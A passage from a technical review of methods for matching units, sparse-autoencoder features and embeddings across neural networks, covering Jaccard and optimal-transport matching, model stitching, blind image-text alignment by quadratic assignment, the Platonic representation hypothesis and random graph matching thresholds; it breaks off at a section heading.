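Kutomanov (2026), in *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks*, records only whether a ReLU unit's activation is above zero, not its size. The distance between two units is the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the fraction of inputs activating at least one of the units that activate both. If each unit is active on 100 inputs and they share 80, then 120 inputs activate at least one, and the distance is 1 − 80/120, or 0.33. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing with the smallest total distance.

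Kutomanov tested this on two networks with 32 hidden units each, trained to classify points in the plane as inside or outside an ellipse. Across 16,000 sample points, the mean distance between matched units was 0.156. Two pairs had distances above 0.8, while no other pair exceeded 0.45, so the one-to-one rule seems to have forced together units that had no good match left. A faster version, which estimates the distances from short summaries of each profile, gave the same match for 28 of the 32 units.

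The low mean is weaker evidence than it seems, because small input spaces make units look alike whether or not the networks learned the same thing. With two inputs, each unit is active on one side of a straight line. If both networks had 32 lines through the centre at random angles, the best pairing would have a mean distance of roughly 0.2. The method therefore needs a test on larger networks with a random baseline.

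### Shared neurons in large models

In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) looked for Rosetta neurons in much larger networks. They compared feed-forward units from four families of language models, with roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters, on about 10 million tokens of text. They matched models of similar size and counted the pairs of units that were mutual nearest neighbours.

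Different models split text into different tokens, so we have to line up their activations before matching units. Dravid and colleagues keep only the token boundaries that both models share. If one model splits "unhappy" into "un" and "happy" and the other keeps it whole, the shared span is the whole word, and the method averages the first model's two activations.

The number of shared neurons grew as the total number of units raised to a power between about 0.5 and 0.7. A model with ten times as many units therefore has about three to five times as many shared neurons, and their share of all units is at most half as large. From the smallest model, with about 40,000 units, to the largest, with about 2 million, the share falls to between 14% and 31% of its initial value. Image models with up to 5 billion parameters followed a similar curve.

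The matching procedure alone cannot explain this growth. When Dravid and colleagues shuffled one model's inputs, so that the two models' activations no longer came from the same text, only about 20–100 pairs remained, and the number didn't grow steadily with size. Untrained networks also had few matches. Accepting units among each other's few best matches, instead of only the single best, gave more pairs and similar exponents. This addresses the concern that near-duplicates in a large network might compete to be the nearest neighbour, which would make the single-best rule stricter as networks grow.

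Dravid and colleagues explain the curve with a model in which features compete for clean units. The feature of rank $r$ has importance proportional to $r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ above 1. Giving it isolation $s_r$, meaning the strength of its signal in its cleanest unit relative to everything else there, is worth $r^{-\beta}\log(1+s_r)$. The isolation of all features together cannot exceed a budget proportional to the number of units $N$. At the optimum, a little more isolation is worth the same for every feature that receives any, which gives

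$$s_r = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} - 1$$

for features up to a cutoff rank $r_0$ and zero beyond it. Adding up these values gives a total that grows as $r_0^\beta$. The budget then makes $r_0$, and with it the number of features clean enough to match, grow as $N^{1/\beta}$. Exponents of 0.5–0.7 correspond to a $\beta$ between about 1.4 and 2.

This explanation assumes that networks have more features than units and mix the less important ones, which fits poorly with the evidence that most units have one main role. Dravid and colleagues support the explanation by showing that, in larger Pythia models, the outputs of shared neurons concentrate on fewer words, while those of the remaining neurons are much less concentrated. However, a unit can have a single role without promoting particular words, so a low score doesn't prove that it mixes features. Units could also be unshared because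 the two networks divide the same features differently.

Shared neurons may be good places to start interpreting a model. Dravid and colleagues used a shared neuron that responds to JavaScript to pick out the JavaScript functions from a collection written in several programming languages. It scored 0.98 on a scale where 1 means finding every JavaScript function and nothing else. An unshared unit that also responded to JavaScript scored 0.09.

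### Matching SAE features by direction

Within one network, SAE features can be matched without running any inputs. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a direction at layer 19 can be compared with a direction at layer 20. *Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024) does this for the language model Gemma 2. Its method, SAE Match, uses linear assignment to find the one-to-one pairing of features with the smallest total squared difference between the SAEs' weights.

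SAE Match uses SAEs that switch a feature on only if its activation exceeds a learned threshold, and these thresholds grow with depth because the activations do. If two features have directions of length 1 but thresholds of 2 and 6, the weakest contributions they can make to the reconstruction have lengths 2 and 6. Before comparing features, SAE Match multiplies each direction by its threshold and divides the encoder weights by the same number to keep the SAE's output the same. This improved the matches.

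Balagansky and colleagues had a language model judge whether the descriptions of matched features meant the same thing. Almost no pairs of descriptions did before about layer 10, but many did in later layers, where features stayed recognisable for about five layers. Each early feature may respond to several unrelated things, with its description covering only one. Matched features in the early layers still tended to activate together, so some of those matches may be better than their descriptions suggest.

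They also skipped a layer and used the matched features to estimate its output. From layer 10 on, this raised the model's loss only slightly. But in a test on layers 20 and 21, passing on the earlier SAE's reconstruction without any matching raised the loss even less. The small increase is therefore better evidence that one layer changes the stream little than that the matches are good.

Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, represent each feature by the places where it is most active instead of by one direction. They take the positions in a text where the feature has its strongest activations $a_t$ and give each position the weight $a_t/\sum_u a_u$. Each position is represented by the network's activation vector there, taken from the same layer for both features. The distance between two features is the least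 cost of moving one set of weights onto the other:

$$D(i,j) = \min_{\pi}\sum_{p,q}\pi_{pq}\,C_{pq}$$

where $C_{pq}$ is the distance between the vectors at positions $p$ and $q$, and $\pi_{pq}$ is the weight moved between them. Suppose one feature has weights of 0.75 on "Paris" and 0.25 on "Lyon", another has 0.5 on each, and the two vectors are 2 apart. Moving a weight of 0.25 over a distance of 2 costs 0.5. A feature that is active only on "Marseille" can still be close to both if its vector is nearby.

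Cao and colleagues matched 100 sampled features in each test and had a language model judge how many pairs had the same meaning. The table shows the percentages for their method, the cosine between directions, and SAE Match.

| Model and layers | Semantic optimal transport | Cosine of directions | SAE Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 5 to 6 | 68 | 66 | 56 |
| GPT-2, 5 to 11 | 23 | 20 | 22 |
| GPT-2, 0 to 11 | 17 | 12 | 10 |
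| Gemma 2 2B, 12 to 13 | 59 | 20 | 17 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 to 25 | 34 | 10 | 7 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 0 to 25 | 35 | 8 | 8 |

The advantage is large for Gemma and small for GPT-2. A likely reason is that the GPT-2 SAEs take the residual stream as input, while the Gemma SAEs take the outputs of single feed-forward blocks. Two blocks can represent the same information in different directions, in which case comparing directions fails. The judge may also favour the new method, because the captions it was given were based on where the features were active, and the method uses the same information to match them.

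Replacing features with their matches is a more independent test, but it showed little difference between the methods. For Gemma's layers 12 and 13, the loss was between 2.7477 and 2.7480 with every method. A small blind test on features for adding two digits supports the new method better. Volunteers who saw which sums activated each feature ranked the new method's partners well above those from the other methods.

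All of these tests compare features of one model. The optimal-transport method could also compare two models, since it needs only the same text and one set of vectors for measuring distances. Matching by direction can do so only if the directions are first translated from one model to the other.

### Translating features between language models

One way to avoid translation is to go back to correlations. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal universal feature spaces across large language models* (2024), Lan and colleagues paired SAE features of different models by how strongly their activations correlate. They then found that the directions of the paired features had similar geometry across models. Because they had chosen the pairs by correlation, the geometry served as a separate check on whether relations between features in one dictionary agree with those in the other.

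Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, instead learn to translate activations between models. They run the same text through a smaller and a larger model of one family and fit two linear maps, one each way, each with a constant offset. They train the maps to minimise the error of each map and the error after mapping an activation to the other model and back. If $P$ is the matrix from the smaller model to the larger one, a feature with direction $d$ in the smaller model has direction $dP$ in the larger one.

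To test the maps, Chen and colleagues started processing a text in one model and finished in the other. Passing activations from GPT-2 Small to GPT-2 Medium gave a loss of 3.08, compared with 3.07 for the small model alone and 2.77 for the medium one, so the transfer discarded very little of the small model's information. The transfer from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model to the 9-billion-parameter one worked less well, with a loss of 3.28, compared with 2.52 or less for either model alone.

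The translated features are useful even when they are imperfect. A whole translated SAE was a better starting point for training than random weights. If an SAE already existed for the smaller model, starting from its translation took 30–50% less computation to explain about 90% of the variance in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. Directions that make a model answer in another language also carried over between the Gemma models, but they worked well for some languages and hardly at all for others.

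Chen and colleagues also compared features before and after translation by how they contributed to predicting the next word. Features for sentence structure, such as the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently. Features for meaning tended to transfer either well or badly, perhaps because the larger model uses its extra dimensions for more specific meanings.

The map gives every feature a direction in the other model, even if that model doesn't use the direction. It also cannot cover the larger model's extra dimensions. To pair features, a researcher would still have to compare the translated directions with a dictionary trained on the second model, and could use linear assignment for that.

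### What edges could add

When node similarities are available, a matcher can combine them with relations inside each network:

$$\max_{M}\ \sum_{i,s} M_{is}\,r_{is} + \lambda \sum_{i,j,s,t} M_{is}\,M_{jt}\,e^A_{ij}\,e^B_{st}$$

Here $e^A_{ij}$ and $e^B_{st}$ are edge values within the two networks, and $\lambda$ sets how much they count. When $\lambda = 0$, the problem is linear assignment.

Edges can break ties between pairs of units that correlate equally well. Suppose units P and Q of network A each have a correlation of 0.7 with both X and Y of network B, and R in A clearly matches Z in B. If R has an edge of 0.6 to P and 0.1 to Q, while Z has an edge of 0.1 to X and 0.6 to Y, then P–Y and Q–X are the better pairs. Multiplying the corresponding edges and adding the products gives 0.6 · 0.6 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.37 for these pairs, compared with 0.12 for P–X and Q–Y.

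Comparing the weights between units can also correct matching errors caused by the choice of inputs. If every sampled text that mentions a stadium also mentions football, the "stadium" and "football" units will have nearly the same response profile, and noise will determine how they are paired. Their weights to later units may still differ, because one makes "stadium" more likely as the next word and the other makes "football" more likely.

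How much edges help depends on how they are measured. Correlations between units of the same network add nothing when the response profiles already match perfectly, because equal profiles produce equal correlations. They can help when the matches are imperfect, but any bias in the inputs affects both the correlations and the profiles. Weights and causal influence are more independent evidence because they describe what a unit takes as input and what it affects, but they help only if the two networks connect their features in similar ways. Chen and colleagues found a feature in GPT-2 Small that switches off an attention head. After translation to GPT-2 Medium, it still switched off a head, but it also switched another one on.

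The weight-based methods offer a partial comparison of linear and quadratic matching. Adding outgoing weights and repeated passes helped far more with the ResNet50 networks than with the VGG11 ones. Those methods did not start from response profiles, so adding edges to good correlations could help much less. A direct test would match the same units with $\lambda = 0$ and with $\lambda > 0$, then swap the matched units and measure which pairing changes the output less.

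The argument for using edges is strongest when the two networks cannot be run on the same inputs. Without shared inputs, $r_{is}$ cannot be computed, but each network's internal correlations and distances still can.

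## Matching representations by internal distances alone

An image model and a language model share no inputs, but the distances within each model may still follow the same pattern. If the image model places cats near dogs and far from aeroplanes, and the language model does the same with the words, this pattern may show which images go with which words. In the two graphs, each node is a concept or a single example, and each edge is the distance between two embeddings, the vectors that a model (often called an encoder) produces for whole images or texts.

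This kind of matching can pair "cat" in one network with "cat" in the other, but it doesn't match the units that respond to cats. The matched examples can then serve as the missing paired inputs, both for comparing units and for fitting a map between the two spaces. If the rows of $X$ and $Y$ hold the embeddings of matched examples, a standard formula, orthogonal Procrustes, gives the rotation or reflection $W$ that brings $XW$ closest to $Y$. $W$ then translates feature directions, as the learned maps between language models did. Fitting $W$ requires many matched examples, though, because ten examples span at most ten dimensions and leave most of a rotation in 768 dimensions undetermined.

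### Starting from some known pairs

Early work on matching images to text relied on some known pairs. In *Do Vision and Language Encoders Represent the World Similarly?*, Maniparambil, Akshulakov and colleagues (2024) embedded photographs and captions from the COCO dataset with separately trained image and text encoders. They gave the solver 320 correct pairs and used it to match another 500 photographs to their shuffled captions.

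They scored a matching by centred kernel alignment (CKA), which tabulates the inner products between all the examples in each model, centres both tables, and computes the cosine between them, treating each table as one long vector. With 5,000 captions in the correct order, the CKA was 0.72. Shuffling a fifth of the captions lowered it to 0.46, and shuffling all of them lowered it to 0.01. Finding the order with the highest CKA is a quadratic assignment problem, which they solved with a version of the Fast Approximate QAP algorithm that keeps the known pairs fixed.

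With DINOv2, an image encoder trained without labels or captions, the method matched 66% of the captions correctly. A linear map fitted to 320 known pairs matched 45%. Maniparambil and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which scores each candidate pair by the CKA that results from adding it alone to the known pairs, then runs a linear assignment on the scores. This matched 64%, so the relations among the unmatched examples added little to what the known pairs provided.

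### Removing the known pairs

Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match!*, used no known pairs at all. They started from an image dataset with $N$ labelled classes and averaged the embeddings of all the images in each class, which gave one point $x_i$ per class. On the text side, they averaged the embeddings of several descriptions of each class to get the points $y_i$. The solver knows which images belong together but not what their class is called. It looks for the permutation $\pi$ that minimises the Gromov-Wasserstein objective:

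$$\min_{\pi}\ \sum_{i,j}\left(\|x_i-x_j\| - \|y_{\pi(i)}-y_{\pi(j)}\|\right)^2$$

The Gromov-Wasserstein objective is the squared mismatch from the triangle example in computer vision, with classes in place of keypoints. The supplement to *It's a (Blind) Match!* compares it with two other objectives on CIFAR-10, using DINOv2 and a sentence encoder. On average, Gromov-Wasserstein matched 72% of the classes correctly, compared with 42% for CKA and 31% for nearest-neighbour overlap.

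### The Hahn-Grant solver step by step

Ten classes have only about 3.6 million possible matchings, so a computer can try them all. For larger problems, Schnaus and colleagues adapted the Hahn-Grant solver, a dual method that raises a lower bound on the cost of any matching. For every candidate pair $i$–$s$, the solver has a table with the costs of combining it with each other candidate $j$–$t$. It repeats three steps:

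1. Solve a linear assignment on each candidate's table. The minimum is the least that any matching containing this candidate must pay, so the solver moves this amount out of the table and makes it the candidate's price.
2. Solve a linear assignment on the prices. Every matching must pay at least this minimum, so the solver adds it to the lower bound and subtracts it from the prices.
3. Spread what remains of each price evenly over that candidate's table, where the next round can use it.

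The cost of combining two candidates appears in both candidates' tables, so before solving one table, the solver moves into it whatever remains of these costs in the other tables. The solver stops when the bound no longer rises.

In the triangle example, we can compute the bound without moving any mismatch between tables. Combining A–Z with B–X and C–Y gives a mismatch of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while combining it with B–Y and C–X gives 9.25, so A–Z gets the smaller value, 0.05, as its score. In the same way, B–X gets 0.02 and C–Y gets 0.05. These three candidates form the assignment with the lowest total score, which gives a lower bound of 0.12. The matching itself has a mismatch of 0.06, or 0.12 when each distance is counted once from each end, as in the formula above. The bound equals this mismatch, so the first round already proves that no matching is better.

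The original solver stores $N^4$ costs for $N$ classes, or 100 million for 100 classes. The Gromov-Wasserstein objective factorises into one table per model, so Schnaus and colleagues store only these and a running list of corrections, about 2 million numbers for 100 classes. They compute each candidate's table when they need it. They also start from the best result of 100 runs of simpler solvers, and check every assignment found during the search as a possible solution. Each round still requires $N^2+1$ linear assignments, so the solver is no faster in principle than the original.

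### Results of blind matching

Schnaus and colleagues tested 32 image encoders and 27 text encoders. Most combinations beat the 10% accuracy expected by chance on two datasets with the same ten classes. DINOv2 did best, with 80% on CIFAR-10 and 100% on CINIC-10, which takes its images from ImageNet. An image encoder's training method mattered more than its size. Trying every matching guarantees finding the one with the best score, so the remaining errors on CIFAR-10 came from differences between the two models' distances.

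They also compared solvers on CIFAR-10, for a combination of encoders whose best matching is completely correct.

| Solver | Accuracy | Average cost | Runs that found the best matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random matching | 6.5% | 1.81 | 0% |
| Linear approximation of CKA | 18.5% | 0.53 | 5% |
| Optimal transport | 33.5% | 1.31 | 0% |
| Fast Approximate QAP | 38.0% | 0.55 | 0% |
| Dual method with fusion moves | 94.0% | 0.33 | 90% |
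| Gurobi, a commercial solver | 100% | 0.32 | 100% |
| Factorised Hahn-Grant | 100% | 0.32 | 100% |

The Fast Approximate QAP algorithm closed about 85% of the gap between the cost of a random matching and the best cost, yet matched most of the classes incorrectly. On the video frames of the jumping child, by contrast, an approximate solution was nearly as accurate as the optimum. When a matching is based only on distances, very different matchings can have fairly similar costs.

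The larger tests used subsets of the classes in CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, two datasets with 100 classes each. Schnaus and colleagues used the correct pairing to choose subsets on which the two models' distances agreed especially well, so the results show that some large sets of classes can be matched blindly, but not that an arbitrary set can. Accuracy was often high below 40 classes and fell as the problems grew. The solver proved its solutions optimal up to about 40 classes, but at 100 classes a wide gap remained between the bound and the best matching it found. CLIP did best on most of the larger problems, but its image encoder had already been exposed to language through training on captions.

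Averaging by class also requires labels. To avoid using them, Schnaus and colleagues grouped CIFAR-10 images into ten clusters with the k-means algorithm and matched the cluster centres to the class names. The best combination of encoders classified 51% of the images correctly, which is far above chance but well below the accuracy of ordinary classifiers.

### Ranks instead of distances

The same pairs of concepts can be the most similar in two models even when the similarity values differ. One model may give high values only to near-synonyms and low values to nearly all other pairs, while the other spreads its values evenly. *RankAlign* (Zhao, Fiorucci and Ballan, 2026) therefore replaces each similarity with its rank among all pairs in the same model, then solves the same quadratic assignment problem. The paper proves that if all pairs have the same order in both models, without ties, the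 correct matching has the best score.

Their experiments use a refined version that gives the most similar pairs extra weight. With 100 classes there are 4,950 pairs. Before rescaling, the closest pair gets a value of 9.2 and a pair in the middle of the ranking gets 0.7. The refined version also adds a second set of ranks, which order each class's neighbours separately.

The table shows the share of correct matches on CIFAR-100 with CLIP and a sentence encoder. The distance columns give the results of blind matching with the Gromov-Wasserstein objective.

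| Solver | 50 classes, distances | 50 classes, ranks | 100 classes, distances | 100 classes, ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Approximate QAP | 26% | 98% | 4% | 66% |
| Optimal transport | 4% | 98% | 1% | 69% |
| Factorised Hahn-Grant | 77% | 98% | 15% | 79% |

Using ranks helped much more than using a better solver. With 100 classes, the two simpler solvers took about 3 seconds, while the Hahn-Grant solver used its full 5 minutes. CIFAR-100 has only 100 classes, so the results in the last two columns cannot depend on choosing a favourable subset, though they do vary with the encoder. Across three image encoders on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, using ranks gave roughly 30–60% accuracy with 100 classes.

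Ranks don't always help. On groups of noisy web images, they raised DINOv2's accuracy from 59% to 96% but lowered CLIP's from 77% to 68%. On chest X-rays, accuracy for five encoders rose from 6–10% to 23–65%, though some encoders' results varied widely between runs. The method also needs reliable class averages. When Zhao, Fiorucci and Ballan moved 40% of the images in each ImageNet-100 class to wrong classes, accuracy fell from 74% to 42%.

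### Fitting a map to thousands of examples

A quadratic solver cannot handle tens of thousands of single photographs and captions. Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry as a Rosetta Stone*, use one only to get started and then fit a map. Their method, GeoWarP, works as follows:

1. Draw 10,000 images and 10,000 texts at random, and group each set into 30 clusters.
2. Match the 30 image clusters to the 30 text clusters by maximising CKA, using the fusion-move solver from computer vision.
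3. Repeat the first two steps 30 times and average the results into a rough map between the spaces.
4. Use this map to score single images against single texts, and pair them by linear assignment in blocks of 10,000.
5. Fit a rotation to these pairs with orthogonal Procrustes.
6. Match new batches under the current rotation and refit it, 100 times in all.

The first matching has to be good because the later steps only refine the map they start from. When Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues varied the parts of the method, the quality of the cluster matching mattered most.

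Error here is the share of texts that rank ahead of the correct one for a given image, so random ranking would give 0.5. GeoWarP's average error over 21 combinations of encoders on COCO was 0.154, which means that about 154 captions in a pool of 1,000 would rank ahead of the right one. CLIP, which learned from 400 million image–caption pairs, had an error of 0.0006. When the images and captions came from different datasets, GeoWarP's error was 0.236, so it doesn't depend on every image having its own caption. The map mostly recovers coarse distinctions, such as the type of scene or the broad category of an object.

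This is still useful for classification. With the same encoders that gave 37% in the earlier cluster-matching test on CIFAR-10, GeoWarP reached 69%. A few known pairs also improve the map a lot. With 20 known pairs, GeoWarP matched or beat five of seven competing methods that were given 1,000 pairs.

Models of the same kind were much easier to align. For ten pairs of text encoders, GeoWarP's error rounded to zero at four decimal places. Across datasets from several sciences, CKA accounted for 69% of the variation in GeoWarP's success. But computing CKA requires the correct pairing, so it cannot predict whether the method will work when the pairing is unknown.

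### Pooling several encoders

The search for a map between two encoders often fails. Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Pairwise to Collective*, make it more reliable by using several encoders for images and several for text. The image encoders can all process the same images, and the text encoders the same texts, so the correspondences within each group are known. Their method, ConsensusAlign, joins the embeddings from all the image encoders and reduces them to 768 dimensions, and does the same for the text encoders. It then uses GeoWarP's procedure to fit one rotation between the two pooled spaces. Each encoder is connected to its pool with orthogonal Procrustes, which requires no search.

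Yin and colleagues tested seven image encoders and three text encoders on COCO, running each of the 21 combinations five times. They counted a run as a failure if its error was above 0.05.

| Method | Average error | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gromov-Wasserstein matching, then a fitted rotation | 0.467 | 103 of 105 |
| GeoWarP | 0.146 | 68 of 105 |
| ConsensusAlign | 0.010 | 0 of 105 |
| Rotation fitted to 41,391 correct pairs | 0.004 | 0 of 105 |

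The pooled spaces probably resemble each other more because the quirks of individual encoders average out. Their CKA was 0.73, compared with 0.48–0.68 for single pairs of encoders. Adding encoders doesn't always help, though. Some runs failed when Yin and colleagues added image encoders that were inconsistent with the rest. Giving those encoders less weight fixed this.

The same experiments show two reasons why a search for a map can fail. In 44 of 48 moderate failures, the search missed a better solution, since the map from the pool scored better on GeoWarP's objective than the map GeoWarP found. In 15 of 17 failures with errors close to chance, the better map did not score better on the objective, so a longer search would not have helped. Pooling didn't solve this second problem for radiology images or for molecules with text descriptions. The wrong maps scored better on the objective,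 and the error stayed at about 0.5 in both cases. With correct pairs, the errors could have been 0.15 and 0.06.

A high score on the objective therefore doesn't show that a map is right. Yin and colleagues found a better test: whether maps between other encoders pair the same images with the same texts. For a randomly chosen successful map and failed map, the successful one has higher agreement 97% of the time and a better objective score 87% of the time.

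The five approaches use quadratic assignment to different degrees.

| Approach | What it matches | Known pairs between the two models | Role of quadratic assignment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maniparambil and colleagues | Single images and captions | 320 | Solves the whole problem | Pairing |
| *It's a (Blind) Match!* | Class averages | None | Solves the whole problem | Pairing |
| RankAlign | Class averages | None | Solves the whole problem, using ranks | Pairing |
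| GeoWarP | Single images and texts | None needed | Matches 30 clusters to start the search | Rotation |
| ConsensusAlign | Pooled images and texts | None needed | Matches 30 clusters to start the search | Rotation |

The two methods that fit a rotation are the most useful for transferring features between networks, because the rotation can be applied to any direction. Their experiments tested retrieval and classification, but not the transfer of SAE features. A coarse map between images and text would probably bring a feature for "dog" close to its counterpart but might confuse the features for two breeds. The near-perfect results for text encoders are more promising for comparing two language models. But if both models can process the same text, correlating their features' activations is simpler.

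### Do different models' distances converge?

All of these methods assume that separately trained models place concepts at similar distances. The Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed in 2024, goes further and holds that models' representations become more alike as the models improve. For their main evidence, they took each image's ten nearest neighbours in an image model and its caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model, and counted how many were the same. The overlap was larger for better language models. The trend was very weak when similarity was measured with CKA instead, as *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) points out.

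Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that a model's width and depth can inflate similarity scores. When they corrected for this by comparing each score with the scores unrelated representations would produce, neighbour overlap still grew with model size, but most of the growth in CKA disappeared. They concluded that models converge on local neighbourhoods but not on the overall arrangement. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, add that sharing neighbours is a much weaker form of agreement than sharing a whole representation, so the original evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis does not establish it.

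This is compatible with GeoWarP recovering coarse structure better than fine detail. Gröger and colleagues studied whether agreement increases with model size, while GeoWarP depends on how much agreement there already is. Two models can have similar coarse distances even if larger models are no more similar than smaller ones. The success of ranks also fits the criticism, since ranks use the order of the similarities and ignore their exact values.

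Some of the agreement may not come from learning. The supplement to *It's a (Blind) Match!* shows that shuffling the captions reduces the similarity between language models and trained image models. Shuffling also reduces the similarity for untrained image networks and raw pixels, though it is much lower to begin with. This is probably because related images often have similar colours. For example, many animal pictures have green landscapes in the background.

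Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, looked for the layers and dimensions that models have in common. For an image model and a language model on captioned Wikipedia images, the overlap peaked at 14%, compared with about 1% by chance. The peak was in the later layers but never the last. Two image models, or two language models, reached about 50%. Roughly 100 dimensions were enough to capture most of the agreement between images and text, although the language models had between 1,536 and 5,120. A rotation fitted to image and text embeddings may therefore carry little information about features outside these shared dimensions.

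Herbst and colleagues also tested whether better language models are still more similar to image models, since Koepke and colleagues had found that this trend did not extend to newer models. Similarity correlated weakly to moderately with performance on a test of general knowledge, both on the Wikipedia images (0.46) and on another set with short captions (0.26). The correlation was 0.66 with detailed human-written captions, and still 0.59 after a language model shortened them to a tenth of their length. Herbst and colleagues conclude that the trend persists if the captions describe the images well. Similarity did not correlate significantly with performance on mathematical problems, so the trend may be limited to knowledge that images and text share.

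Sparse features may explain part of the agreement. Bangachev and colleagues trained SAEs on the embeddings of image, text and combined models and measured neighbour overlap again, using the SAE features instead of the original embeddings. The overlap increased for most pairs of models, especially for pairs that process different kinds of data. They suggest that models agree about which attributes an input has but weight them differently. Inputs that share many attributes would then be neighbours in every model, while longer distances could differ. If so, blind matching might work better with distances between SAE activations than between raw embeddings. Bangachev and colleagues also found that text models agree more about common words than about rare ones, so common concepts are the safer choice of nodes.

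Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, prove that two models can learn the same representation without sharing any data. Their theorem covers encoders that learn to give similar embeddings to two views of the same scene, such as two photographs or two captions, without giving every input the same embedding. If every photograph and every caption identifies its scene, the image encoder and the text encoder have the same training problem with different inputs. If that problem has only one solution up to rotation, the two encoders learn the same representation up to rotation. Real captions describe only part of a scene, so these conditions hold at best approximately.

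The theorem suggests that the choice of training views matters as well as scale. Balestriero and LeCun trained a text encoder with 109 million parameters on texts that described the same image. Its neighbour overlap with DINOv2 was 18.4%, compared with 15.4% for a language model with 72 billion parameters. When they used GeoWarP's procedure to connect it to image encoders without paired data, it also classified images more accurately than the language models in the original tests.

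They also prove a limit on what can be learned from unpaired data. In the models the theorem covers, every dimension has the same variance and no two dimensions are correlated, and this stays true after any rotation. The averages and correlations of the two sets of embeddings therefore can't identify the right rotation. A method without known pairs has to use finer structure, such as the positions of clusters, and that structure has to look different from different directions.

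## How much distortion and symmetry a match can survive

A matching based on edges can have the best possible score and still be wrong. If the edge values contain enough random error, some wrong matching will fit better than the right one by chance. If one network spreads apart inputs that another packs together, the errors follow a pattern and don't average out. If the data are symmetric, as an isosceles triangle is, a wrong matching fits exactly as well as the right one. A better solver doesn't fix these problems, because it can only find the best score, and the correct matching either doesn't have that score or shares it with others.

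### Random errors in the edges

Wu, Xu and Yu (2021), in *Settling the Sharp Reconstruction Thresholds of Random Graph Matching*, worked out how much random error a match can survive. In one of their models, every pair of nodes in the first graph has a random weight. The second graph has the same nodes in shuffled order, and each of its weights has correlation $\rho$ with the corresponding weight in the first. All other weights are independent. For large $n$, the outcome depends on whether $\rho^2$ is above or below

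$$\frac{4\ln n}{n}$$

Above this threshold, the matching that maximizes the sum of products of matched weights is almost certain to be completely correct. Below it, no method can correctly match even 1% of the nodes. The required correlation is about 0.049 for 16,384 nodes, the size of a typical SAE dictionary, and about 0.10 for 3,000 nodes.

A weak correlation $\rho$ between corresponding weights is enough because there are so many pairs of them. Identifying the correct one of $n!$ possible orderings takes about $n \ln n$ nats of information. Each pair supplies about $\rho^2/2$ nats, and there are about $n^2/2$ pairs, so together they supply about $n^2\rho^2/4$. Setting the two amounts equal gives the threshold, $\rho^2 \approx 4 \ln n / n$. Larger graphs tolerate more noise because the number of edges grows faster than the number of nodes.

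Sparse graphs contain less information. *Achieving Almost Exact Recovery in Almost Quadratic Time* (Cheng, Wang and Ying, 2026) sets out the standard model step by step. The model starts with a random parent graph. Each of the two graphs keeps each parent edge with probability $s$, independently of the other graph, and the nodes of the second graph are then shuffled. An edge in one graph therefore also appears in the other with probability $s$.

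Suppose each of 16,384 nodes has 30 edges on average, and a fraction $s$ of the edges recur in the other graph. A node has about $30s$ recurring edges, and the chance that it has none is about $e^{-30s}$. If $s$ is 0.2, roughly 41 nodes have no recurring edge, and nothing in the graphs identifies their partners. The expected number of such nodes falls to one when $30s = \ln 16{,}384 = 9.7$, so about a third of the edges must recur for the whole matching to be recoverable. Wu and colleagues proved that this condition is also sufficient for large sparse graphs.

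### What fast algorithms can achieve

These thresholds determine when the best-scoring matching is correct, but finding that matching could still require searching an impractically large number of candidates. *Random graph matching at Otter's threshold via counting chandeliers* (Mao, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gave the first polynomial-time algorithm that works at an explicit constant correlation in both sparse and dense graphs. The algorithm describes each node by how often certain small trees occur around it, then pairs nodes with similar counts. It works when the squared edge correlation is above about 0.338, which means a correlation above about 0.58. In sparse graphs, the correlation is almost the same as $s$.

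Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Graph Matching in Random Geometric Graphs I* why larger trees add useful information only if $\rho^2$ is above 0.338. A tree with $m$ edges contributes a squared signal of about $\rho^{2m}$, which shrinks as the tree grows, while the number of different tree shapes grows as about $(1/0.338)^m$, or roughly $2.96^m$.

In the example with 30 edges per node, the correct matching is recoverable in principle once about a third of the edges recur, but the fast algorithms for sparse graphs need about 58%. *Low-Degree Hardness of Detection for Correlated Erdős-Rényi Graphs* (Ding, Du and Li, 2023) gives evidence, but not proof, that no fast algorithm for sparse graphs can work with fewer. It shows that methods based on low-degree polynomials, a broad class of efficient algorithms, probably can't even detect that two sparse graphs are related when the correlation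 is below 0.58.

Above 0.58, the remaining obstacle was running time. The running time of Mao and colleagues' algorithm grows as a power of $n$ that is always above 9 and rises without limit near the threshold. *Near-Quadratic Error-Free Graph Matching above Otter's Threshold* (Cheng, Wang and Ying, 2026) reduced the power to about 2. The new algorithm accepts a pair of nodes only if it finds five pairs of their neighbours whose surroundings look related. A wrong pair could pass this test only if the graphs contained a small group of nodes with at least two loops, and sparse random graphs of this kind almost never do. The algorithm leaves a few nodes unmatched at first but makes no wrong matches, and it can use the correct matches to match the remaining nodes.

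Dense graphs are easier to match. *A polynomial-time iterative algorithm for random graph matching with non-vanishing correlation* (Ding and Li, 2023) gives an algorithm that works at any fixed positive correlation when the average number of edges per node grows as a power of $n$. *A polynomial time iterative algorithm for matching Gaussian matrices with non-vanishing correlation* (2022) gives the same result for weighted graphs. But the exponent in the running time rises as the correlation falls, so these algorithms would take impractically long at a correlation of 0.049, which is enough in principle to match 16,384 nodes.

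### Why feature graphs differ from random graphs

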